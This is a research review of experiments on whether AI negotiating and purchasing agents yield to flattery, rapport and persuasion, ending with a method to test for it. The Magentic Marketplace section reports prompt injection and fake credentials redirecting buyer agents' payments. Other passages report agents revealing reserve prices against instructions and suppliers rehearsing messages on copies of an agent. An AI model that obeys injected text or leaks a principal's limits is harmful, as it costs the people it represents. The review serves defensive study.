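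Buyl and colleagues also had the agents play an investment game, in which an agent decides how much of a budget to send to its partner. The partner receives a multiple of that sum and may return some of it. The table shows how the share invested changed after two kinds of small talk, averaged over the three models.

| Budget | Small talk without instructions | Small talk with compliments |
|---|---|---|
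| $10 | +11.1 points | +5.6 points |
| $1,000 | −4.4 points | +3.9 points |
| $100,000 | −7.1 points | −0.6 points |

Attempts to build trust mostly raised Gemini's investments, while DeepSeek invested noticeably less when the stakes were high. Rapport changed opinions much more reliably than it changed how much money the agents sent, and money is what a principal stands to lose. Sending money in this game can also be sensible, since both sides gain if the partner returns enough.

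The agents' own reports of trust were a poor guide to how they behaved. Buyl and colleagues gave them an 18-question psychological scale measuring how much they trusted their partner. Ways of building rapport that raised an agent's stated trust tended to lower its investment at medium stakes, with a correlation of −0.54. People's ratings of sincerity were a similarly poor guide in the word-of-mouth experiment. A principal will therefore learn little by asking its agent whether a supplier has won it over.

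### The same tactic against different models

Early work on AI negotiation suggested that an agent could gain a lot by changing how it behaved. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games between language models. A GPT-4 agent instructed to fake desperation and beg raised its payoffs by 20% against an ordinary GPT-4 agent.

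Another agent was told to be cunning and to insult and humiliate its opponent. In a game over how to split $100, it got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. But its average payoff was only about $49, roughly what an agent with no special manner earned, because many of its games ended without a deal and paid nothing. Luca and colleagues found the same problem with angry buyers two years later.

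These results were consistent with the idea that the right emotional appeal could win better terms. However, GPT-4 was the only model that received the appeals. If it yields to begging more than other models do, begging would generally gain less than 20%. The gain may also have come from the desperate agent asking for different amounts, as warm agents could in the MIT competition.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested the same manipulative text on several models. In this simulated market from Microsoft, customers' agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors by dealing with businesses' agents. Some businesses added a persuasive tactic to their descriptions, such as invented awards, made-up customer reviews or warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Others tried prompt injection.

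The manipulation tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted the psychological tactics well, though a strong prompt injection had some success with Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. Prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the manipulative business, and the two small models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or invented popularity.

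Every model received the same text, so the differences came from the models. None of these tactics was flattery, though, and most gave the agent false information. An agent that believed the claim about food poisoning had a good reason to go elsewhere.

An agent that resisted manipulation could still be a careless buyer. In a separate test, Bansal and colleagues recorded which proposal agents accepted when several businesses made offers. Every model strongly favoured the first to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to manipulate, took the first proposal every time in some conditions. A business facing that agent would have gained a great deal by replying quickly, even though fake awards would not have helped it.

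### A tournament that varied both sides

Measuring how much each side matters requires testing many agents in both roles. Sakhawat and Sadab (2026) designed a game for this in *AREG*. One agent, the holder, has won $100 in a lottery and tries to keep it. The other, the requester, plays a friendly, enthusiastic salesperson or fundraiser and tries to get as much of the money as possible. Eight models played 280 games.

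The holders differed widely. GPT-5.2 gave nothing in 65.7% of its games, and the older Mixtral 8x7B in only 5.7%. Models that were better at persuading were not clearly better at resisting persuasion. The correlation between the two skills was 0.33, which could easily be chance with only eight models.

In the game, Sakhawat and Sadab asked the requesters only to act as friendly fundraisers, but the requesters often invented names, organisations and cases of hardship. Some holders may therefore have given money because of a false story rather than a pleasant tone.

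*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, October 2026) used the same basic game to calculate how much of the outcome depended on each side. Its fifteen agents ranged from small open models to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and included two models that the researchers had trained to persuade. They played 1,049 games, and each agent played every other in both roles. Each side could send up to ten messages. This time the requester was raising money for a cause and could use emotional appeals but not threats or deception. The holder could give if it thought that reasonable, but it was instructed to prioritise keeping as much money as possible.

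A judge model read each reply and recorded any definite promise of money. On 60 randomly chosen replies, its figures differed from human annotators' by 22 cents on average. The holder kept more than half of the money in 83.2% of games.

### Splitting the variance

When a holder gives away $60, the requester may have been persuasive or the holder may have been generous. Unlike a single game, a tournament can separate these explanations, because every holder faces the same requesters. A small invented example with two holders and two requesters shows how.

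| | Requester X | Requester Y | Holder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder A gives | $10 | $14 | $12 |
| Holder B gives | $50 | $54 | $52 |
| Requester's average | $30 | $34 | $32 |

The overall average is $32. Each holder's average is $20 away from it, and each requester's average is $2 away. Variance is the average of the squared distances, which is 400 for the holders and 4 for the requesters. These add up to 404, the variance of the four results, so the holders account for 400 ÷ 404, or 99%, of the variance and the requesters for 1%.

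Real games also contain luck, so Sadab and colleagues fitted a model of this form:

share given = overall average + holder effect + requester effect + remainder

Their version also had a term for the kind of appeal. The holder's identity accounted for 47% of the variance and the requester's for 2%. Most of the remaining half was variation between repeated games played by the same two agents. In a second calculation, only about 3% of the variance came from particular requesters doing well against particular holders.

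Variance is based on squared differences, so it makes the gap look larger than it is in dollars. In the invented example, holders differed ten times as much as requesters but accounted for a hundred times as much variance. Converted roughly to dollars, the real figures give a typical difference of about $22 between holders and $4.50 between requesters, or five to one. The gap is still big, but even $4.50 out of $100 would matter to a company that negotiates with thousands of suppliers.

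The result also depends on which agents took part. Three holders, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek-V3.2, gave away almost nothing, while one of the models the researchers had trained gave away 83.5% of its money. By a rough calculation from the holders' averages, this one agent accounts for about half of the variance between holders. A company is unlikely to choose such an agent on purpose.

Sadab and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the three strongest holders and without their own two models. The holder's share of the variance fell to 22% and the requester's rose to 4%. In money, the typical difference between holders was a little over twice that between requesters. The holder still mattered more, but the ratio of the two shares could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 8.9.

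### What the requester's 2% leaves out

The 2% share for the requester's identity measures differences between requesters, and all fifteen had nearly the same instructions, so the small share doesn't show that a requester's words have little effect. Similarly, if every salesperson in a shop smiles at every customer, comparing their sales can't show how much smiling helps.

Nearly all the requesters were trying to be liked. They wrote down their strategy before each message, and 35.5% of these strategies were gratitude or rapport, 17.1% were emotional appeals, and 0.6% were explicit logical argument. The tournament had no neutral requester to compare them with.

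Sadab and colleagues also measured features of the messages, such as length, urgency, thanks and requests for specific sums. These features explained about 14% of the variance on their own, and added 3.6 percentage points when the analysis already included both agents' identities. Expressions of gratitude still went with larger gifts after the researchers accounted for those identities.

This is the tournament's closest evidence on warmth, but it is hard to interpret. Thanking a holder warmly may get a requester more money, but a requester that has just received $20 will also say thank you. Similarly, games in which the holder gives something last longer and contain more requests, so the researchers treat the figures as an upper limit on what the messages contributed.

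### Changing the appeal

The researchers deliberately varied one part of the appeal. In half of the games, the requester raised money for one identifiable person, and in the other half for a group of people in a humanitarian crisis. Some research has found that people give more to a single named victim, though a large replication did not find this effect.

The instruction changed what requesters wrote. They named a person in 79.9% of messages when raising money for an individual and in 43.5% when raising it for a group. The holders gave about the same share of their money in both cases, 19.8% for individuals and 22.0% for groups.

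A difference this small could mean that the appeal had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. To find out, the researchers ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects above a chosen size. The test ruled out effects above their chosen limit of a fifth of a standard deviation, about $6.50 per game. The advantage of a named individual was probably no more than about $1.10.

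The result is good evidence that this change of story made little difference to these agents. But both versions were appeals for sympathy, with no praise for the holder or attempt to get to know it. The result therefore doesn't show whether a supplier should compliment a procurement agent, and Sadab and colleagues say that it doesn't cover messages in general.

### Saying no to the first request

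The holders that lost least were usually those that most often gave nothing in their first reply. The rate of such refusals ranged from 27% of games for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and its correlation with total losses was −0.73. Both measures came from the same games, which could have inflated the correlation, so the researchers also measured refusals in one half of each holder's games and losses in the other half. The correlation was then −0.75.

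An agent could also keep most of the money without refusing at once. Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave something at the start, but only $4.53 on average, and it lost 10.8% overall.

Holders rarely seemed to give in gradually. They gave nothing in 47% of games and all of their money in 11%, and they rarely gave more than half without giving it all. In 398 of the 557 games in which a holder gave anything, it first gave money in its opening reply, before the two sides could have built any rapport. Holders that started giving later lost slightly more on average, 41.6% of their money compared with 38.5% for those that gave in their opening reply.

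The size of the first gift was more informative. Holders that began with $5 or less eventually gave everything in 4% of games, while those that began with $25 to $50 did so in 80%. Sakhawat and Sadab had found a similar link between first gifts and total losses, and suggested a foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes the holder more likely to agree to larger ones. If that were the main cause, very small first gifts should often have led to large losses, but they seldom did. A large first gift more probably shows that the holder was generous to begin with.

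The two tournaments seem to disagree about refusal, but they appear to measure it differently. In the earlier one, holders that said "no" or "I will not" did slightly worse, while those that asked for proof did better. The later one appears to count any first reply without a gift as a refusal, since its most generous holder refused in 29% of games and gave money in the other 71%. A holder that answers "Can you send me the charity's registration?" would then count as refusing. Keeping the money at the start seems to matter, whatever words the holder uses. A holder may also say "no" more often because the requester keeps asking after an earlier success.

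### Noticing the persuasion

The agents wrote private reasoning before each message, so Sadab and colleagues could check whether holders did better when they recognised the requester's tactics. They searched the reasoning for terms such as "manipulation", "guilt" and "emotional appeal". A holder's odds of giving money were about a third lower on turns when it named a persuasion attempt in its reasoning than on its other turns.

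This looks like the persuasion knowledge that people use against salespeople. But the reasoning may reflect a decision rather than cause it. A holder that is about to refuse has a reason to mention manipulation, just as someone who has decided not to donate may complain about pushy fundraisers.

How often an agent recognised persuasion was also a poor guide to how much money it kept. Claude Opus 4.6 named a persuasion attempt on 21.5% of its turns and gave away 30.2% of its money, while Llama 4 Maverick named one on 4.6% of its turns and gave away 5.6%. The search terms did not include flattery or praise, so these figures don't measure how often a holder noticed a requester trying to charm it.

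### Training an agent to give or refuse

The clearest evidence that the receiving agent matters comes from an experiment in which Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 8,000 persuasive conversations about subjects such as charity, health and finance. A company might use similar data to build a sales assistant. The model always played the persuader, so it saw almost no examples of refusing a request.

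As a holder, the original model gave away 12% of its money, while the model trained to persuade gave away 84%, including an average of nearly $30 in its first reply. Despite its training, the second model collected 19.8% as a requester, close to the tournament average.

The researchers blame the missing refusals, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They had no comparison model trained on conversations that included refusals. They also ran the trained model on their own computers in a compressed form, while the original ran through an online service. And they added a short empathetic opening to most of the persuader's messages in the training data, so the model learned to sound warm as well as to persuade. A comparison model trained in a cold style, like those of Ibrahim and colleagues, would show whether the empathetic openings contributed to the losses.

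Training in the other direction was just as effective. The researchers trained an even smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate 842 replies from games in which Grok 4 or Grok 4.1 Fast had given nothing. Qwen3-4B's losses fell from 95% to 1%.

They also trained a copy of the same small model to ask for money, using successful messages from two DeepSeek models. Against two other small models, this training raised its share of the money from 43.6% to 68.0%. Finally, they had the trained and untrained versions play each other. The table shows the requester's share of the money.

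| | Untrained holder | Holder trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained requester | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Requester trained to persuade | 99.0% | 2.1% |

A better requester gained 8.4 percentage points against the weak holder and 2.1 against the strong one. The results show that one round of training could protect an agent from both requesters. They don't prove that training the holder is always more effective than training the requester, because the untrained requester was already taking 90.6% from the weak holder and had little room to improve. The results come from a single small model and one training run for the holder.

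### From a donation game to a negotiation

The holder in this game does best by refusing everything, because it gets nothing in return for its money. A negotiator also has to accept good offers. In the microphone example, a buyer's agent that rejected every price would miss a worthwhile deal. The trained Qwen3-4B had learned to keep $100, but the researchers did not test whether it could still recognise a good deal.

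The skill that matters in a negotiation is knowing when to stop conceding. The tournament provides little evidence about this skill, because in most games the holder gave away nothing, almost nothing, or everything. An agent that would never give $50 to a charming fundraiser might still pay a charming seller $84 for the microphone when it could have bought it for $78.

Part of the difference between holders may also reflect how closely each model follows the instruction to keep the money, rather than how it responds to an appeal. Sadab and colleagues did not test a neutral instruction, such as giving whatever seems reasonable, and they suggest that one might shrink the holder's share.

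This is less of a problem for procurement than it sounds. A buyer's agent has a similar instruction, to get the lowest price it can, and a friendly seller could win if the agent fails to follow it. Zhu and colleagues' buyers often failed to do so even when the seller used no charm. A principal wants a model that keeps to its instructions when a stranger is pleasant, whatever the reason. But the tournament can't show how much harder the pleasantness made this, because the same holders never faced a cold requester.

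Unlike a fundraiser, a counterparty in a price negotiation also makes offers, which influence the result. In NegotiationArena's sales between GPT-4 agents, the seller's opening price correlated with the final price at 0.716. The opening price also mattered a great deal in the car negotiations run by Cosentino and colleagues. The counterparty could therefore account for well over 2% of the result in real bargaining, even if its tone makes no difference. A seller facing such an agent might gain more by opening at $96 instead of $90 than by praising its patience.

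## Whether AI agents are easier to win over than people

To find out whether agents are easier to win over than people, researchers would have to compare how much a counterparty's warm wording costs those who negotiate through an AI agent with how much it costs those who send a person. Examples of agents making bad deals with friendly sellers aren't enough, because a friendly seller might have got a higher price from a human buyer too.

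### What a fair comparison requires

The quantity to measure is the difference between two warmth effects:

extra susceptibility = warmth effect on agents − warmth effect on people

Testing whether agents are easier to win over than people takes four groups. People and agents play the same role with the same private instructions, and a scripted counterparty makes them all the same offers. Half of the people and half of the agents get neutral messages, and the rest get warm ones. The table gives invented results for the microphone sale, assuming every negotiation ends in a deal.

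| Buyer | Average price, neutral seller | Average price, warm seller | Warmth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $78 | $81 | $3 |
| Agents | $84 | $86 | $2 |

These agents overpay whatever the seller's tone, but warm wording raises what they pay by $1 less than it raises what people pay, an extra susceptibility of −$1. A researcher who tested only the warm seller would see agents paying $86 and people $81 and wrongly conclude that the agents were easier to charm.

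The stakes should match too. Volunteers with no money at stake may concede just to be nice, so human participants need a bonus that depends on the price they negotiate. Both groups should also get the same information about who is writing to them, because people bargain differently with an AI. The answer will still depend on which people and which agents take part. In the fundraising tournament run by Sadab and colleagues, agents with the same instructions gave away between none and 84% of their money, so results from one agent can't be assumed to hold for the others.

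No published study seems to have tested whether flattery or rapport wins over AI negotiating agents more easily than people. In September 2026, Vaccaro and Curhan still listed this comparison as future research. They propose having an AI negotiator with a fixed personality face both people and other agents.

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) has the closest design, varying an AI's warmth and other traits in simulated negotiations and with real users. In the low-stakes simulations, only personality traits such as agreeableness had sizeable effects, and agreeableness moderately lowered the points earned. With real users, the AI's traits mattered most, and a warmer AI got better ratings. Real people may therefore respond more to an AI's warmth than simulated people do. This is limited evidence about negotiating agents, because the simulated people were models playing ordinary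 people rather than agents guarding a principal's budget, and better ratings don't show that users conceded more.

### The same tricks tried on people and agents

Two experiments from 2025 tested the same dark patterns on people and AI agents, although on web pages rather than in conversation. Dark patterns are deceptive designs that steer users towards something they do not want, such as a pre-ticked box for expensive delivery.

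Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, built 600 tasks, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, and collected another 100 from real websites. The tasks contained tricks meant to steer the user to an unwanted result. On versions of the built pages without the trick, neither people nor agents ended up with that result. With the trick, people fell for it 31% of the time and agents 60% to 79%, depending on the agent. The gap was widest for social proof, such as doubtful reviews or notices about how many people are viewing a product. People fell for it 18% of the time and agents 60% to 94%.

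The way the researchers built these pages may have biased the test against agents. An AI agent tried each task first, and its result helped make the trick harder. But on the tasks from real websites, people fell for 33% of the tricks and agents for 55% to 71%, so this bias can't explain the whole gap.

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added similar tricks to 55 live consumer websites and found hardly any gap between people and agents. The 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of the tricks, and the best of five agents avoided 68.3%. Both groups fell for pre-ticked options, confusing wording and hidden information more than half the time, but avoided fake social proof more than 85% of the time. The finding on social proof contradicts the result from Cuvin and colleagues.

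The trick closest to an emotional appeal was confirm shaming, in which a page tries to make users feel guilty for declining, such as with a button that reads "No thanks, I enjoy paying full price". People and agents both avoided this trick more than 85% of the time, too. Guilt is not flattery, but the result is weak evidence against the idea that emotional wording works especially well on agents.

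### People and models haggling over the same house

Other studies compare how people and models bargain when no one is trying to charm them. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used the sale of a house listed at $240,000. The seller should accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer should pay no more than $235,000. The human results came from a 2023 experiment led by Mourad Heddaya, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper. Four small OpenAI models each negotiated against themselves 100 times, both in free conversation and by exchanging only numbers.

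| Negotiators | Median price, conversation | Median price, numbers only | Seller's surplus, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | $5,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | $3,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | $1,300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $0 |

People split the gains evenly, while two of the models typically sold at the lowest price the seller could accept. When selling, three of the models often revealed that price early, against their instructions, the kind of mistake a charming buyer would try to encourage. But charm can't have been the main cause of the low prices, because prices were almost the same when the two sides exchanged only numbers.

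The model buyers fixed on $225,000, which Shah and colleagues also count as a failure, but this was the best price available to a buyer, and the model buyers did better than the human ones. The experiment found that the models were weak sellers, not that they were weak negotiators in general. Because each model negotiated against itself, the results can't show how those sellers would have done against a person.

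The researchers also measured how each side paced its concessions. They fitted an S-shaped curve to its offers:

offer in round x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here d is the level around which the offers moved, b is half the distance they covered, a is how quickly they moved and c sets when they moved fastest. From this they calculated a rigidity score, where T is the number of rounds:

rigidity = 1 − 1.32 ÷ (|a| × T)

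Dividing 1.32 by |a| gives the number of rounds in which a negotiator conceded fastest. Human buyers had an |a| of 0.64 over an average of 5.6 rounds, so they made their fastest concessions in about two rounds and held fairly firm in the others. Buyers on GPT-4.1-mini had an |a| of 0.008 over five rounds, so they conceded at a steady pace throughout. A seller who gets a little more with every message has good reason to keep the conversation going, and small talk is one way to do so.

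People also adapted to the situation better than the models did. When Shah and colleagues gave the models stronger or weaker alternatives and more or less time, most of the models ignored the difference or conceded more when they were in the stronger position. The researchers conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but four small models from one company are weak evidence for that. Liang and Xu later found that the strongest models negotiated much better than the weakest.

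### Who concedes more

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), Qian, Zhu and colleagues had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then had models play the same games. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so trades could benefit both sides. Players could propose, accept or reject swaps but could not chat. The people kept their profits.

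In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, while the models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one, and more of their proposals would have lost them money.

People and models never played each other, so each model's generosity went to another copy of itself. The results therefore don't show whether a friendly counterparty could exploit such a generous agent, though it seems that one could. The models also date from 2024. Qian and colleagues warn that people who learn they are facing a generous model may start to bargain harder.

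Supply-chain experiments give mixed evidence on whether AI agents are easier to win over than people. In *Talking terms*, Kirshner and colleagues had models bargain as retailers and suppliers over quantities and wholesale prices. They took their figures for people from a 2021 experiment by Davis and Hyndman, according to Interlake Mecalux's *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior*. According to Liang and Xu, the models were more inclined than people to reach agreement, which created more value overall but may have divided it less equally.

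Chen and Huang (2026) had human retailers bargain with model suppliers. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) report in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* that the results mostly resembled those of bargaining between two people. When the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the models got higher prices and took more of the gains. However, Liang and Xu note that the model suppliers needed explicit guidance about their minimum profit to bargain consistently. A model with clear limits can therefore bargain about as well as a person, at least when the person has little chance to persuade it through conversation.

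### Measuring agents against game theory

Some researchers compare agents with an ideal strategy instead of with human behaviour. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* uses auctions, markets and public goods games with a calculable Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The models conceded more than they would have at equilibrium, and anchoring and pressure could sway them.

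An opponent can exploit these mistakes. But people also depart from equilibrium, so an agent can concede too much by this standard and still concede no more than a person would. The Osaka experiment by Fu and colleagues makes it possible to compare agents with people.

In this game, two players divide 100 points. The first player makes an offer, and the second can accept it or make a counteroffer. If the first player rejects the counteroffer, they make a final offer. If the second player rejects that, both get nothing. Each round of delay reduces the first player's points to 60% of their value and the second player's to 40%.

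Game theorists solve such a game backwards from the last round. In that round, the first player could demand all 100 points, which would be worth as much to them as 60 points one round earlier. The second player must therefore offer 60 in the second round and keep 40. Those 40 points are worth as much to the second player as 16 points in the first round, so the first player can open by offering 16.

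People offered other people 41.7 points on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 offered people exactly 40 in 253 of 260 games. Both averages were about 25 points above the equilibrium offer. Testing only the model would have shown that it gives away far too much, but not that people in the same position gave slightly more.

When GPT-5.4 rejected an opening offer, its counteroffers gave the other player 58 to 59 points on average. In the same position, people offered 27 points to other people and 19 to the AI. The model's counteroffers were close to the 60 points that the theory recommends, so their generosity doesn't necessarily mean the model is softer. When people played each other, only one of the 15 low counteroffers led to an immediate deal, and 11 of those games ended with nothing for either side.

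The model's mistake was rejecting the opening offer. A counteroffer of 58 left it with 42 points, worth 16.8 after the delay. In 40 of 41 cases, it would have earned more by accepting the opening offer. People often made the same mistake.

Newer models can also settle too slowly. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and lost 21% to 34% of the possible gains to the delay. The strongest models took longer than the weakest. A buyer's agent that haggles for longer may get a better price, but it also gives a sociable supplier more time to build rapport with it.

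### The ChatGPT car sale of 2023

The idea that people can easily talk a model into a bad deal draws heavily on *Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023). In 41 negotiations, visitors to a public event tried to buy a used car from ChatGPT 3.5, which opened at $45,000. Some visitors got it to accept absurd prices by giving it misleading information or exploiting its poor reasoning. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) still cites this experiment as evidence that people can easily exploit models.

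The experiment was a weaker test of that claim than it sounds. The model had no price limit to break. Its instructions, which visitors could read, gave a range of $10,000 to $50,000 for similar cars and told it both to "negotiate hard" and to agree on a fair price. No human seller faced the same tricks for comparison. Only about 60% of the negotiations ended in a deal, so even this model often refused to sell.

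Newer models rarely fail so badly. The strongest models Liang and Xu tested accepted no loss-making contracts, although no one was trying to trick them. *TERMS-Bench* tested 13 models, and the leading ones almost always closed a deal but differed in how much surplus they won, how well they used clues about the other side and how reliably they followed the rules. The question now is therefore whether a pleasant supplier can get an extra 2% out of an agent, which the car sale doesn't show.

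### How people treat an AI on the other side

A human counterparty may also treat an agent differently from a person. In the Osaka experiment, people offered GPT-5.4 an average of 38.2 points, compared with 41.7 for another person. They proposed an even split in 9 of 130 offers to the AI and 27 of 130 offers to people. People who moved first earned 56.3 points against the AI and 51.4 against other people. A rough calculation suggests that most of this difference came from fewer games ending in no deal.

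Afterwards, those who had faced the AI reported less anger and disappointment. They were also marginally more likely to say they had probed for the lowest offer it would accept. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a much larger experiment that fits this pattern. Its 3,552 participants showed less trust, fairness and cooperation in classic economic games when they knew their opponent was a language model.

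A real company pays for a procurement agent's concessions, unlike those of the AI in most of these games. Fu and colleagues tested whether this matters by sometimes paying participants what an AI agent had earned against someone else. Under this rule, people did not offer the AI significantly more, but they accepted 97.6% of its uneven offers, up from 86.0%. Concern for others may not be the only explanation, because participants' own payment could also depend on an AI's earnings.

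These results suggest that a human supplier will feel freer to exploit an agent than to exploit a human buyer. They don't show whether the supplier will flatter the agent more or less, because the players in Osaka could send only numbers. Someone who thinks compliments don't work on software may not bother with them. Curhan told MIT Sloan that many people assume they might as well be rude to a bot, and he thinks they are wrong. But a supplier who would be embarrassed to flatter a purchasing manager heavily doesn't have that reason to hold back with an agent.

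An AI agent that gives a friendly counterparty even slightly better terms could be easier to win over than people are, because warm wording may win few or no price concessions from people. In the experiments by Jeong and colleagues, sellers gave warm buyers worse prices than tough ones. In *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025), people acted as suppliers negotiating with a chatbot buyer. The competitive chatbot got better prices than the collaborative one, which earned more trust. Neither study compared warm wording with neutral wording, though, so it remains uncertain how much warmth itself affects the prices people give.

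### Reasons to expect a difference

The usual argument that agents are easier to win over than people is based on their training. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that a model trained to be agreeable may concede too early, and Qian and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their models' generous trades. But this training would probably make an agent concede more to everyone. It would increase the effect of warmth only if friendly messages triggered the trained agreeableness more than neutral ones did, which neither study tested. People also learn to be agreeable, and many find it hard to refuse someone who has been kind to them.

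A better argument that AI agents are harder to win over is that software can hold them to an exact limit, while a human buyer with the authority to exceed a budget can talk herself into doing so. But an agent can still overpay within its limit, and if the limit is written into its instructions, the agent can reveal it, as the house sellers did.

Agents don't get tired either. A buyer at the end of a long day may accept a poor offer just to get home, but an agent can bring the same care to its thousandth supplier as to its first. This advantage holds across many negotiations but is doubtful within a single long one, because models tend to become more sycophantic as a conversation goes on. An agent may also answer every message from a supplier who keeps chatting, when a busy person would end the conversation.

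Preference training can make an AI agent act as if it wanted approval, so the claim that agents have no wish to be liked is only partly reassuring. Unlike a purchasing manager, though, an agent has no personal reason to protect its relationship with a supplier at its principal's expense, because the supplier can't take it to lunch, offer it a job or become its friend.

The strongest reason for concern is that a counterparty can practise on a copy of the agent. Fu and colleagues did something similar for research when they gave GPT-5.4 every possible opening offer from 0 to 100 points, 100 times each, and recorded its 10,100 responses. The model started afresh each time, whereas a human buyer would remember the earlier offers and soon stop replying.

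A supplier could use the same method to test compliments. Suppose it writes 50 friendly messages, and their effects on the agent's average price follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of $2. An ordinary experiment would find that warmth has no effect on average. But the best of 50 messages would typically lie about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so the supplier can expect it to gain about $4.50 per sale. It can then send that message to every buyer who uses the same agent.

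Testing messages on a model beforehand helps a supplier only if the wording matters and the supplier runs enough trials to tell a good message from a lucky one. Meincke and colleagues found that the effect of a persuasive appeal on a model varied a great deal with its wording. The supplier would also need to know which model the agent runs on and guess its private instructions well enough for the results to carry over. Popular models and standard procurement software make that easier, since many companies may be using nearly the same agent, whereas a salesperson has to find the right compliment for each purchasing manager.

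## How to test an agent for susceptibility to flattery and rapport

A principal can practise on a copy of its AI agent, as a supplier can, but the principal also knows which model the agent runs on and what its private instructions are. It can therefore measure the warmth effect before a supplier starts looking for one.

In such a test, the agent negotiates the same deal hundreds of times with a scripted counterparty, which writes warmly in half of the negotiations and neutrally in the rest. The hard part is keeping everything else the same.

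### Keeping the offers the same

A simple program should set the seller's prices, such as the $96, $90, $84 and $78 in the microphone sale, and decide when to accept a bid. For example, it could accept any bid at or above the next price on its list. It also needs fixed answers to likely questions, such as whether the microphone comes with a stand.

If a language model played the seller, an instruction to be friendly could change its prices as well as its tone, which is why the MIT competition couldn't isolate the effect of friendly wording. Even a small change in price could hide the effect of a compliment, because opening prices strongly influence final ones, as they did in the car negotiations run by Cosentino and colleagues. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), three older Gemini models buying a camera each paid $5 to $15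 more on average when the seller opened at $550 instead of $520.

If the same model plays both buyer and seller, the results also may not hold against other counterparties. A model that tends to split the difference, for example, will do so in both roles.

### Writing warm and neutral messages

The program attaches a prepared message to each price. These sentences could accompany the $84 offer:

| Ingredient | Sentence |
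|---|---|
| Praise | "You clearly know a lot about microphones." |
| Similarity | "It sounds as though we both like a simple deal." |
| Small talk | "It finally stopped raining here this morning." |
| Gratitude | "Thank you for being so patient with me." |
| Neutral | "As the listing says, the microphone is three years old." |

Each of the four warm ingredients, including praise, is either present or replaced by a neutral sentence, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions. The neutral sentence repeats something the agent already knows, so it keeps the messages about the same length without adding information. Each ingredient appears in half of the versions, so every negotiation contributes to all four comparisons.

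Friendly sentences can easily imply a concession. "For you, I can do $84" suggests that the seller makes exceptions, and "I'd love you to have it" suggests that he is keen to sell. Researchers can catch such sentences by showing the messages to people who don't know the purpose of the test and asking them to guess the seller's lowest price. The guesses should be about the same for warm and neutral messages. The same people can rate how friendly each message sounds, much as Vaccaro and Curhan recommend for checking an agent's assigned personality.

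Small talk before the first offer also makes the conversation longer, so a test of its effect needs control conversations with the same number of exchanges on a dry subject, such as the format of delivery labels. The experiment by Buyl and colleagues had no such control.

Researchers should also write several versions of each sentence, because wording can greatly change an appeal's effect. Some can make the seller's motive more obvious than others. "Thanks for sending the measurements so quickly" refers to something the agent did, and any polite person might write it. "You're the best negotiator I've ever dealt with" is plainly insincere in a first message, especially just before a price. If obvious flattery works less well than plausible flattery, the agent may be giving it less weight, as people often do with flattery from salespeople.

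### Running the negotiations

The program should choose a version at random for each negotiation. If all the neutral negotiations ran on Monday and all the warm ones on Friday, a model update in between could look like an effect of warmth.

The agent's instructions must be the same in the warm and neutral negotiations, but the test should be repeated with different instructions. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) used two wordings of its agents' roles and, in one experiment, also removed the instruction to maximise from the prompts. Similarly, testing a buying agent with and without a firm instruction to get the lowest price would show whether a friendly seller gains more when that instruction is absent.

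Some negotiations end before the counterparty has shown much warmth. An agent that accepts $96 at once never receives a compliment planned for the third message. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models build AI agents, has a simulated business user put pressure on the model. If the pressure never arrives, the benchmark records the run as "no signal" rather than a pass. It also excludes runs where the pressure arrives only in the user's last message, because the model had no chance to respond. A test of flattery should likewise report how many agents received each compliment and could still reply.

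The main calculation of the warmth effect must include every negotiation, however short. A warm first message may be the reason an agent agreed to pay $96, and leaving out that negotiation would hide the largest loss the seller could cause. The calculation must also include negotiations that end without a deal, each with a surplus of zero, because warmth may lead to deals on poor terms in difficult negotiations that would otherwise have failed.

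Crashes are different from impasses. Sadab and colleagues ran a fundraising tournament in which the requester's model failed on the first turn of 35 games, and they scored these games as wins for the holder. Li and Shi instead reject any run in which the agent never replied or an error on its side ended the conversation early. If such runs were counted, a crashed agent could appear to have resisted every compliment.

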